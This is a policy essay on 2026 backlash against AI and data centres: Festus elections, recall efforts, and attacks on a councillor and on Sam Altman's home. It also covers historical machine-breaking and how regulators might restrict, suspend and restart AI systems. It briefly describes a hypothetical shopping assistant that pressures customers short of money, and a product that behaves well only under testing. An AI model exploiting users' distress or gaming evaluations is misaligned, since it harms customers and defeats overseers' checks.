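In Festus, a small city near St. Louis, the developer CRG wanted to build a $6 billion data centre on 360 acres. Hundreds of residents filled a school gym on 30 March 2026 to ask the city council to reject it. The council approved a set of rules for the project by six votes to two. Eight days later, all four council members standing for re-election lost to opponents of the data centre, as KCUR's *Voters in a Missouri town ousted every incumbent council member* (2026) reports. One of the four, Brian Wehner, had voted against the latest measure but had supported earlier steps.

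Residents were angry about secrecy as well as the data center itself. They had obtained text messages in which an unnamed official called them "a sideshow of uneducated people". A residents' group and four property owners sued the city and the developer two days after the election. They alleged that officials had met the developer in private and withheld information, according to KBIA's *Data center opposition group sues Festus and proposed developer* (2026).

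The election changed the council, but the project was still going ahead in late April, according to KCUR's *Missouri residents opposed a data center. Their effort became national news* (2026). In May residents filed petitions for a recall vote, which could remove the mayor and three council members before their terms ended. The county clerk said volunteers had collected well over the required number of signatures, though her office still had to check them. The officials' lawyer said that disagreeing with an official's decisions was not a valid reason for a recall, according to KCUR's *Data center opponents in a Missouri town file to recall mayor* (2026).

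The council rejected the recall elections 4–3 in June (Carbery, *Festus City Council derails recalls*). In August the mayor had no plans to put a proposed temporary ban on data centres on the council's agenda. At the end of that month a judge dismissed the case about the recall elections (Carbery, *Festus council recall suit dismissed*).

Opponents of the data centre could reasonably feel that they had won an election and gained very little. Yet the local reports describe them responding with petitions and lawsuits, which suggests that people may keep using lawful channels even after several defeats. Partial success, both their own and in other Missouri cities, may encourage them to continue. They had replaced half the council, and St. Charles had passed a one-year moratorium after an earlier proposal by the same developer. KCUR (2026) also reports that voters in Independence removed council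 members who had given tax breaks to another data centre.

### State bills and the November elections

State politicians responded quickly. Data Center Watch counted more than 300 state bills on data centres in the first six weeks of 2026, and proposals for a statewide moratorium in 14 states. The proposals came from both parties. Bills are much easier to introduce than to pass, though. Maine fell one House vote short of becoming the first state to impose a moratorium.

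AI's effect on the November elections is harder to judge because voters cared more about other issues and Democrats who campaigned against AI companies were running in a good year for their party. Festus offers clearer evidence because one local issue dominated a small election and every incumbent lost. But it is weak evidence of how a national election would go if the issue were a harmful product such as a shopping assistant, which has no neighbours to organise against it.

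### The attacks of April 2026

Ron Gibson, a city councillor in Indianapolis, said he woke shortly after midnight on 6 April to find that someone had fired 13 shots into his home. Gibson, who had recently supported a data centre in his district, also found a note that read "No Data Centers". The note strongly suggests a motive, but only a trial could establish who fired the shots and why.

Four days later someone threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The US Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) identifies the accused as Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. Prosecutors allege that he travelled to the city to kill Altman and, after the attack, went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. They also say he carried a document that called for killing AI executives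 and investors.

Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty in May to state charges of attempted murder and attempted arson, according to AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026). He also faces federal charges over explosives and an unregistered firearm. His lawyer said he had been campaigning peacefully about the dangers of AI and was having a mental health crisis. At a hearing in July, she said he had been suffering from acute psychosis, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears in court* (2026). The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, when prosecutors must show they have enough evidence for a trial.

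Police have also considered whether he had help. Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, reports that they were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout. The call is thin evidence of a conspiracy. Two days after the firebomb, police arrested two other people on suspicion of negligent discharge over a shot allegedly fired towards Altman's home. That offence does not require an intention to hit anyone.

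If the allegations are true, the San Francisco case fits the five steps only in part. The accused targeted a well-known person, but he wrote about human extinction, a harm he expected rather than one he had suffered. If he had psychosis, it might explain more than any political theory. Neither case involved anger at a product that made its owner money at customers' expense, and two attacks within a week can't establish a trend.

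Counting attacks too broadly can make the problem look larger than it is. In the same month, prosecutors charged a worker with setting fire to a huge warehouse in California. They say he complained about his pay and compared the fire to the 2024 killing of Brian Thompson, the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare. His case may reflect anger at large companies, but it does not belong on a list of attacks against AI because he did not mention AI.

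### What polls can measure

An NBC poll in March 2026 measured AI's net favourability, the percentage of people who view it positively minus the percentage who view it negatively. It was −44 among people aged 18 to 34 and −41 among women under 50, but +2 among men over 50. People can dislike AI and still use it every day.

The killing of Thompson led pollsters to ask more directly about violence. In an Emerson College poll taken about a week later, 41% of voters under 30 called the killing completely or somewhat acceptable, compared with 17% of all voters. The question was about an insurance executive, so it does not measure how many people would approve of an attack on the head of an AI company.

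Such polls probably exaggerate approval of violence. Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues (2022) ran four survey experiments with 4,904 people for *Current Research Overstates American Support for Political Violence*. Many respondents were not paying attention and answered more or less at random. Others interpreted a vague question about violence in different ways. The median estimate of support for partisan violence in earlier surveys was 18.5%, but with clearer questions and attentive respondents the estimate fell to 2.9%.

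Even 2.9% of American adults would be nearly eight million people, far more than have ever attacked anyone for political reasons, so most people who approve of violence in a survey don't commit it. Their approval may still matter, because someone who expects to become a folk hero has one more reason to attack.

### Threshing machines and knitting frames

The Swing riots in England in 1830 are better evidence that new technology can cause unrest. Farm labourers had long earned money in winter by threshing, or beating the grain from the harvested crop by hand. Threshing machines took much of that work away. In the riots, labourers smashed machines, set fire to farms, made threats and demanded higher wages.

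Historians have also blamed bad weather, meagre poor relief and the enclosure of common land. In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) searched newspapers for farm advertisements that mentioned threshing machines and matched them to parishes to find out how much the machines mattered. About 26% of the parishes with such an advertisement had riots, compared with about 14% of the others.

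That difference alone doesn't show that the machines caused the riots, since farmers might have bought more of them in places that were already tense. The researchers therefore compared parishes by soil type, which didn't depend on how discontented the labourers were. Heavy soils suited wheat, the crop that the early machines threshed best. Parishes with more heavy soil had more machines and more riots. This is evidence that the machines caused riots only if heavy soil had no other effect on unrest. That assumption is plausible but not certain, because wheat farming may have affected winter unemployment in other ways.

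Two further results are especially relevant to AI: the same machines led to fewer riots where labourers could find other work, and to more where enclosure had already made people poor. But a labourer could walk to the machine that had cost him his winter's wages, while most people harmed by an AI have nothing comparable nearby.

The Luddites had attacked textile machinery two decades earlier. From 1811, skilled workers in the English Midlands and North broke machines they blamed for low wages and poor-quality goods. They destroyed nearly 1,000 knitting frames in the first three months. Trade unions were illegal, and in 1812 the House of Lords rejected a bill that would have regulated the hosiery trade. That year Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death, and the government sent thousands of soldiers to the affected counties. In January 1813 the authorities at York hanged 17 men.

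Machine-breaking became much rarer after that, but it recurred in places until 1816. The hangings probably frightened people, but trade also improved for a time, so the hangings don't fully explain the quieter years. The Luddites' complaints did not disappear, and the Swing riots began less than two decades later.

### Rival explanations

The evidence that fear for jobs explains the hostility is mixed. This explanation fits the events of 1830 well, and it is consistent with young people's dislike of AI, because many of them are looking for their first job. But young people differ from older ones in many other ways, and neither of the April attacks seems to have concerned a lost job.

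Household costs explain the opposition to data centres better. A resident in Fortune's report complained that utility customers, not the developer, end up paying for new infrastructure. People can hold this view without an opinion about chatbots. A developer that paid the full cost of its electricity and water might win over some opponents, but others would still object to the noise or the loss of a field.

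Distrust of rich companies and the officials who deal with them also seems important. Dan Moore, one of the new council members in Festus, said residents felt the council had ignored them for too long. If secrecy is the main grievance, a chemical plant or a stadium might have caused a similar revolt. To separate anger at AI from anger at secrecy, researchers would need to compare Festus with similar towns where officials were open about a data centre from the start.

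Some of the anger may come from the industry's own warnings. Veilleux-Lepage argues that extremists hardly need ideologues to recruit people against AI because technology executives make the case for them, according to AlterNet's *Americans are fighting rapid technological change — with violence*. AI executives have said that their products could eliminate many jobs or even threaten humanity. Moreno-Gama allegedly wrote about "impending extinction", which fits this explanation. But scientists and campaigners with no stake in the companies have given the same warning, and a great many people have heard it without hurting anyone. If the danger is real, asking everyone to stop warning about it would be a poor remedy.

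Activists or foreign governments might also be stirring up trouble. Data Center Watch notes that national organisations have joined the campaigns against data centres, but in Festus the neighbours seem to have acted first. Erica Carter, who led the recall campaign, had never heard of a data centre before she went to a town meeting about the project. The Justice Department did not allege any foreign involvement when it announced the charges against Moreno-Gama. Foreign governments have often tried to inflame American arguments online and may be doing so here, but that would not show that they started this one.

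Tech Policy Press suggests that hostility to technology is becoming a worldview that can cause violence without help from another ideology. So far, though, events look more like several separate complaints about the same industry, and no single concession would resolve them all. The note in Indianapolis was about data centres, the document in San Francisco was about the survival of humanity, and the voters of Festus wanted a council that listened.

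### Better rules, blunt bans or repression

Unrest has sometimes led to reform, though not always the reform the rioters wanted. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, counted the Swing riots within 10 kilometres of each of 244 English constituencies. Voters who had seen riots nearby were more likely to elect supporters of parliamentary reform in 1831. The Reform Act of 1832 gave more of the middle class a vote but left out the farm labourers, and in 1834 Parliament made poor relief harsher.

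The courts had 19 of the labourers hanged and sentenced about 500 to transportation, mostly to Australia. But the riots slowed the spread of threshing machines in the counties where they took place, so the violence achieved one of its immediate aims.

Violence can also push voters towards repression. In *Agenda Seeding*, Wasow (2020) studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. White voters near nonviolent protests became more likely to vote Democratic, while those near violent protests became less likely to. He estimates that violent protests moved between 1.5% and 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans in 1968, which was probably enough to elect Richard Nixon on a promise of law and order. An attack on an AI executive could similarly help politicians dismiss everyone who wants stricter rules.

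Lawful opposition in 2026 has mostly targeted data centres, because a town can refuse permission for a building but has no power over a model. A moratorium on construction is a sensible response to noise or a water shortage, but an imprecise response to harmful software. If Missouri stopped building data centres, the retailer's assistant would keep running in another state and pressing customers who were short of money. RealPage's software needs so little computing power that even a national ban on new data centres would probably not affect it.

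Governments may also respond by treating critics as a security threat. The Justice Department said it would treat the San Francisco attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that the accused wanted to change public policy by force. That is reasonable for a firebombing, but applying the same suspicion to residents who sue their council would be a mistake. Veilleux-Lepage warns that it could convince more people that lawful opposition is pointless.

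Research on other conflicts gives his warning some support. LaFree, Dugan and Korte (2009) examined six British attempts to reduce political violence in Northern Ireland between 1969 and 1992. Only one, a large military operation in 1972, was followed by a clear fall in the risk of new attacks. In general, they found more evidence of such measures provoking violence than deterring it. However, an armed conflict with organised paramilitary groups is very different from a dispute over AI, and nobody seriously suggests ignoring people who throw firebombs.

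### Whether early restriction calms people

Acting early on a complaint should in theory interrupt the path at its third step, because people who see a complaint succeed have less reason to give up on complaining. Dieter Rucht's comparison of anti-nuclear movements supports this. Governments that talked to opponents early and made some concessions avoided the worst escalation, while those that dismissed or repressed them faced more radical movements. At Creys-Malville in France in 1977, police killed one protester and injured more than a hundred, and some of the protesters' allies later turned to sabotage. Governments did not choose their approach at random, though, and may have found it easier to compromise with movements that were already moderate.

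Restriction can also make people more afraid. In *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception*, Wiedemann and Schütz (2005) gave people information about radiation from mobile phones and masts. Some also read about precautionary measures that authorities could take. Reading about these measures tended to make the danger seem greater, which may be because people assume that nobody would restrict something safe. It did not increase trust in the authorities.

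The two findings may differ because they concern different situations. The nuclear protesters were already worried, so a concession showed them that somebody was listening. Many of the people who read about mobile phones had probably given the subject little thought, and the precautions gave them a reason to worry. A customer in debt because of the shopping assistant already knows that something went wrong, so a ban on the sales pitch is unlikely to frighten her, and a refund might calm her down.

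Restricting a product that has not visibly hurt anyone is more likely to cause alarm, especially if the government keeps its reasons secret, as it did with Anthropic's models in June 2026. It may also annoy the product's users. Publishing the evidence would let people judge the danger for themselves, but in a security case it might also help an attacker.

Even a well-judged restriction will calm only people whose complaint it addresses. Customers of the shopping assistant would have less to be angry about if the retailer had to stop pressuring them. Someone who lives 300 yards from a planned data centre would be no better off, and someone convinced that AI is about to end humanity might see the new rule as proof that politicians were wasting time on minor problems.

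## When to restrict and how far

Public anger is a poor guide to whether an AI system deserves restriction, because people can be furious about a harmless product and unaware of a harmful one. Officials have to ask how much harm a restriction would prevent and what users would lose. They also have to consider objections about fairness and power that are hard to express as gains and losses.

### Arguments for restriction

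The people an AI harms often never agreed to the risk. Tenants do not choose the software that recommends their rent. A shopper chooses to talk to a retailer's AI assistant, but she probably doesn't know that it presses customers harder when they seem short of money, even if a sentence deep in the terms of service says so.

People can't need consent for every loss they cause, though. A shop that lowers its prices takes customers from its rivals without asking the rivals. John Stuart Mill considered such losses in *On Liberty* (1859) and thought society should step in only when somebody competes through fraud, treachery or force. By that test a company may outsell its rivals, but secretly exploiting a customer's distress looks more like treachery.

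Compensation may also come too late. In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972), the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed described two ways to protect people from a loss. Under a liability rule, a company may cause the loss if it pays for it afterwards, while under a property rule it must get permission first. A liability rule works well for a dented car but badly for someone who loses her home after an AI talks her into a ruinous loan, and it cannot compensate someone who has died.

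A liability rule can also leave the retailer with a profit. Suppose a sales pitch earns the retailer $4 million and costs its customers $10 million, but customers recover only a quarter of their losses. The retailer pays $2.5 million and keeps $1.5 million, so it has no financial reason to stop. Courts would have to award four times the proven loss to make the retailer pay for all the harm.

The last argument is that a harmful system can entrench its owner as the owner lobbies and buys rivals, and as customers grow more dependent. This is a good reason to act early, but on its own it would justify restricting any successful company. It is a better argument for blocking a merger, or for making the owner let customers move their data to a rival, than for a shutdown.

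### Arguments against restriction

It is not wrong in itself for an AI to serve a company. If a bank's model correctly predicts that an applicant can't repay a loan, the bank saves money by turning him down. He may be disappointed, but the bank hasn't wronged him and may have kept him out of trouble. Many other people may be happy using the same system and would not agree to lose it, so the argument from consent counts against a shutdown as well as for one.

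Other remedies may work better. The economist Steven Shavell compared lawsuits with safety rules in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Lawsuits have the advantage when a company understands the risk better than a regulator does, and they cost less to run because courts act only after harm occurs. Rules have the advantage when a company couldn't pay for the worst harm it might cause, or when its victims are unlikely to sue. The retailer knows its assistant better than any official does, but a customer who overspends by $50 will seldom sue, so the case for a rule is stronger here.

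An opinion article in CyberScoop argues that adversarial testing, stronger security requirements and clear liability would reduce risk far more than the AI Kill Switch Act. That is plausible for agents that break into computers. Testing would help less with the shopping assistant, because the retailer already knows what the assistant does.

A tax could make the owner pay for harm without a ban, and let the owner find the cheapest way to reduce that harm. In 2019 the economist Paul Romer proposed taxing revenue from targeted advertising, hoping to push platforms towards subscriptions. Revenue is much easier to measure than harm, but a retailer that pestered poor customers would pay the same rate as one that didn't, and the money would go to the government instead of the customers. Competition law helps when customers can leave, but a tenant can't choose which software her landlord uses.

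Public ownership would remove the private profit motive, though governments have motives of their own. Australia's automated "robodebt" system pursued hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients for debts that many of them did not owe. Perez notes that the government had already stopped raising debts this way when a court set one aside in 2019. A public model that competes with private ones may be more useful than public ownership. Swiss universities released one, Apertus, in 2025. Restricting a private model does less damage if a public one is good enough to replace it.

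Officials can also abuse a power to stop AI. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* (2026) reports that a federal judge found the Pentagon's attempt to blacklist Anthropic was probably unlawful retaliation for the company's speech. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein, whose essay Small Wars Journal summarises, argues that the US government has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent standard for using it. These are strong reasons to demand evidence and give judges a role, but weaker reasons to deny officials the power entirely. Governments can close restaurants that poison their customers, even though officials could abuse that power too.

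### Whether a narrow purpose is enough

An owner's intentions are not a reason to switch off a chatbot or to keep it running. A retailer might build one purely for profit and find that it earns most by recommending a cheap kettle that customers like. A well-meant chatbot can still do harm. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, withdrew its chatbot Tessa after users reported that it had given them weight-loss advice.

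Narrow commercial ends conflict with somebody's interests by definition, but the conflict may be trivial. If a shop's pricing program adds a dollar to the price of umbrellas when it rains, the shop profits at its customers' expense, but few people would want a regulator to switch the program off.

The decision to restrict an AI should depend mainly on the harm it causes. The owner's purpose also matters as evidence, because an official has less reason to accept a promise from an owner who profits from the harm. Purpose may also affect the penalty.

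That harm has to be continuing or likely to return, because a restriction can't undo past harm. If the retailer dropped its sales pitch a year ago, customers need refunds, and a ban would add little. The more serious the harm, the further a restriction should go. Losses of $20 per customer may justify a rule and refunds, while a chatbot that encourages suicide may justify suspension. Where harm is irreversible, as with a death, officials should act sooner and on weaker evidence, since they can lift a restriction that proves mistaken.

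A harder case is a deal that takes advantage of someone but leaves him better off. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued in *Exploitation* (1996) that such deals exist and that the state should not always forbid them. A lonely man might pay $70 a month for an AI companion that its owner designed to keep him attached, and be happier than he was before. A ban would take that happiness away. A rule that made it easy to cancel would protect him and let him keep the companion.

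### A worked decision

Suppose a system does H of harm a day and provides B of benefit a day, including its owner's profit. A restriction lasts T days. It removes a share h of the harm and a share b of the benefit, and it costs C once in disruption and backlash. Compared with doing nothing, its value is

value = T × (hH − bB) − C

The example below extends the earlier comparison of the owner's profit with society's gain to a decision with a time limit. Its figures are invented and in millions of dollars.

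Over 30 days, let the harm be 4 a day and the benefit 6. A shutdown removes all of both and costs 20:

30 × (4 − 6) − 20 = −80

A rule against the harmful practice removes 75% of the harm and 10% of the benefit, and costs 5:

30 × (3 − 0.6) − 5 = +67

The table also gives the results for a harm of 10 a day and for a rule that removes only 20% of the harm.

| Restriction | Harm of 4 a day | Harm of 10 a day |
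|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | −80 | +100 |
| Rule that removes 75% of the harm | +67 | +202 |
| Rule that removes 20% of the harm | +1 | +37 |

A shutdown is better than doing nothing only if the harm exceeds about 6.7 a day. Even at 10 a day, a rule that removes more than 41% of the harm is better than a shutdown. The weak rule removes much less than that, so a shutdown is better than the weak rule.

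An official rarely knows in advance how well a rule will work. If the harm is 10 a day, she could try the rule for ten days and measure the result. If it has removed only 20% of the harm, she would shut the system down for the other twenty days and gain 69, which is 31 less than from an immediate shutdown. If it has removed 75%, she would keep the rule and gain 202, which is 102 more than from an immediate shutdown. On average, trying the rule first gains more than an immediate shutdown if the rule has more than about a 23% chance of removing 75% of the harm.

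This assumes that ten days is long enough to measure the harm. It might be if the harm shows up in refunds or complaints, but it would not have been for rent software, which researchers needed years of data to assess. Delay can also raise the cost of a shutdown, as it did for the invented pricing system.

Few proposed laws require anyone to consider the harm a shutdown could cause. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required a developer to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Perez found a similar provision in only one other American proposal.

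### What the sums leave out

Deaths fit badly into such a calculation. When American transport officials compare safety projects, they value preventing one death at more than $13 million. At that rate, a harm of $4 million a day for 30 days equals about nine deaths. If the only choice were to shut the system down or leave it alone, the formula would favour leaving it alone, because its benefits are worth $6 million a day, but hardly anyone would accept nine deaths a month for a shopping assistant.

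As in the earlier formula, the total doesn't show who bears the loss. At a harm of 10 a day, a shutdown prevents 300 of harm and causes 200 in lost benefits and disruption, for a net gain of 100. The case for a shutdown is stronger than that total suggests if the 300 would have fallen on families in debt and most of the 200 is the owner's profit, and weaker if the 200 falls on patients who can't book appointments.

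Rights are supposed to protect people even when total benefit would be higher without them. Adding up gains and losses therefore can't settle whether a bank may reject more Black applicants because, according to its model, this is profitable. Rights also limit what officials may do. American courts would probably examine a ban on what a chatbot may say about politics much more strictly than a rule that applied regardless of what the chatbot said.

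The daily harm may also be uncertain. If it is equally likely to be 4 or 10, the average value of a shutdown is +10, but the true value is either −80 or +100. An unlikely disaster can outweigh everything else. A 1% chance of a harm of 50,000, or $50 billion, adds 500 to the expected harm, more than any figure in the table. People could get the decision they wanted by choosing 1% to support a shutdown or 0.01% to oppose it, so officials should publish the basis for the probability along with the result.

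### From a conduct rule to withdrawal

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that regulators should usually begin with persuasion and become stricter only if a company doesn't cooperate. Companies are more willing to accept mild measures when they face a credible threat of severe ones. Measures for a commercial AI system might escalate in the same way.

| Measure | What it means for the shopping assistant | Evidence that justifies it |
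|---|---|---|
| Conduct rule | It may not use signs of financial distress | Complaints or tests show a pattern of harm |
| Feature ban | It may not offer credit or extras to anyone | The retailer has broken the rule, or nobody can check that it complies |
| Throttling | It may make only a few offers a day to each customer | The harm grows with the speed or number of offers |
| Suspension | It stops for everyone during an investigation | Serious harm continues, and narrower limits have failed or would be too slow |
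| Withdrawal | It does not return, and the retailer deletes it | Repeated repairs have failed, or the product can't work without the harm |

A conduct rule preserves most of the benefit but depends on the owner's cooperation. When a US court ordered Apple to let app makers link to outside payment pages, Apple allowed the links but charged a commission on purchases made through them and added a warning screen that the judge said was designed to put users off (Perez). The court held Apple in contempt. An appeals court upheld that finding but narrowed the remedy, and the Supreme Court has agreed to hear the case.

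A feature ban is easier to check because an inspector only has to see whether the feature is there. Officials can also restrict a feature without removing it. In December 2023 the US road safety regulator recalled about two million Teslas over their Autosteer feature. The recall was a software update that added driver alerts and restrictions, and the cars stayed on the road.

Throttling isn't always a suitable middle step between a feature ban and a suspension. If a limit halves all use of the system in the first example, it removes 2 of harm and 3 of benefit a day, so society loses 30 over the month, before counting any other losses. Throttling makes more sense when speed causes the harm, as with an agent that sells a customer's investments faster than she can read the notices. For such actions, Perez proposes a compulsory delay between an instruction and its irreversible effect. For example,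 a bank might hold a transfer for an hour so that somebody could cancel it.

Suspending an AI requires care because stopping a machine can remove something that was keeping people safe. In 2013, firefighters in Quebec followed railway instructions and shut down a burning locomotive on a parked oil train. Its engine had been supplying the air brakes, which gradually lost pressure until the train rolled downhill into Lac-Mégantic, where the fire and explosions killed 47 people. To prevent similar harm when an AI stops, Perez proposes preparing hospitals, banks and utilities to provide a minimum service without AI, such as assessing urgent patients or authorising payments.

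A suspension can also apply to only one user. California's PAUSE Act, which did not become law, would have stopped a companion chatbot from replying to a user after their second credible sign of crisis within 72 hours, until a human moderator had reviewed the conversation.

Withdrawal is the hardest measure to verify. An outsider can't easily confirm that no copy of a model remains, so when the Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum to delete its models, it relied on the company's sworn statement that it had complied.

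Officials should not have to try every measure in turn. Feldgoise and colleagues accept that a wider incident may justify broader, more disruptive action. If a chatbot is telling people how to kill themselves, a month-long trial of a conduct rule would be indefensible. A company that knows officials always start gently might also break each rule in turn, earning money until officials impose the next measure. Refunds and fines that grow with the length of the violation would reduce that incentive.

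### Conditions for restarting

Perez suggests that each emergency order give its reasons, name the conditions for restarting and who may certify that they are met, and expire after a short period unless officials show again that it is necessary. Affected parties should be able to get a prompt review.

Air safety regulators have more practice at deciding when to restrict a system than anyone in AI. Software on the Boeing 737 MAX could push the plane's nose down because of a faulty sensor reading, and two crashes killed 346 people (FlightGlobal, 2020). China grounded the plane on 11 March 2019, Europe on 12 March, and the US Federal Aviation Administration on 13 March, within days of the second crash and before anyone had established the cause.

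The FAA lifted its grounding order on the Boeing 737 Max on 18 November 2020. Levin (2020), in *FAA gives Boeing 737 Max the green light to fly again*, calls the grounding the longest of a jetliner in US history. Before flying the planes again, airlines had to correct each one, carry out maintenance and train their pilots, under the FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020). The FAA also had to approve every US airline's revised training programme, according to AIN's *FAA Lifts Grounding Order for Boeing 737 Max* (2020). American Airlines resumed Max flights on 29 December, while United and Southwest planned to wait until February and March, according to Law360's *Aviation Watch*.

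The FAA had set no date for the planes' return, which depended on proof that Boeing had fixed the fault. A regulator need not wait for a complete explanation of a fault. When the FAA grounded the Boeing 787 in 2013 after two battery incidents, it let the planes fly again once airlines had modified the batteries by an approved method, even though investigators had not finished.

Proof that one fault is gone is little evidence that a system has no others. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight, and the FAA grounded similar planes until airlines had inspected them. The panel failed because of how Boeing had assembled the plane, which was unrelated to the repaired software.

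A regulator could test the shopping assistant with pairs of invented customers who send the same messages, except that one customer in each pair mentions being short of money. The assistant would fail if it pushed that customer harder to buy. A company might make its product behave well only during tests, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars, so the regulator should also watch refunds and debts after the restart. The retailer could restart the assistant for 5% of its customers and add more if those figures stayed low. Anthropic's models also returned in stages, after the company had trained a new safeguard.

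Before restarting a system, staff may also have to check incomplete transactions, correct records and find scheduled tasks that are still active, Gulf News notes. The article recommends agreeing in advance who may stop the system and who may approve its return. The retailer's sales manager would be a poor choice for either role.

### Whether a fair process wins acceptance

People care about how officials and employers reach a decision as well as what they decide. In Jerald Greenberg's *Using Socially Fair Treatment to Promote Acceptance of a Work Site Smoking Ban* (1994), a company told 732 clerical workers about a coming smoking ban. The company explained the ban either fully or briefly, and expressed either much or little concern for the people affected. Smokers accepted the ban more readily when the explanation was full and considerate. The effect was largest among heavy smokers, who liked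 the ban least.

A chance to comment on a decision can also make it seem fairer. In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), Lind, Kanfer and Earley let some students comment on a work target before an experimenter set it, and let others comment only afterwards. Both groups thought the target fairer than students who could not comment, and those who spoke beforehand thought it fairest. A hearing soon after an emergency shutdown may therefore still be worth holding, although one before the shutdown would be better.

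These effects do not always appear outside the laboratory or office. Mazerolle and colleagues (2013), in *Shaping Citizen Perceptions of Police Legitimacy*, had Australian police follow a respectful script at half of 60 roadside breath-testing operations. Drivers who heard the script thought better of the police, though most drivers did not return the questionnaire. MacQueen and Bradford (2015) tried something similar in Scotland, and drivers' satisfaction fell compared with areas where police worked as usual. A breath test takes only a few minutes, so neither experiment shows how someone would react to losing a chatbot he regards as a friend.

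The 737 MAX grounding had several features that should make a restriction easier to accept. Airlines got almost no notice, but two crashes had made the danger obvious. US airlines owned only about 70 of the planes and had others to use, and the pandemic later left them with far more planes than they needed. The FAA published its order and conditions, and took public comments on pilot training. Regulators in other countries reviewed Boeing's changes independently. Because all these features were present at once, we can't tell from this case which mattered most.

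Flying (2020) reports that victims' families and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader still criticised the FAA's review and what they saw as its close ties to Boeing. They had reason to doubt the FAA's judgement because it had originally approved the plane. For the same reason, an official who helped a government department buy an AI system should not certify its return to use.

The 2010 ban on deepwater drilling shows how a broad order can fail when a regulator doesn't justify its breadth. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded, the US Interior Department stopped deepwater drilling for six months. A judge blocked what he called a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters" because the department had treated every rig as if it were as dangerous as the one that had exploded. According to Perez, the department then replaced the order with another that had the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf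 of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. If a regulator banned every AI shopping assistant because one retailer had exploited its customers, retailers whose assistants had done nothing wrong could rightly make the same objection.
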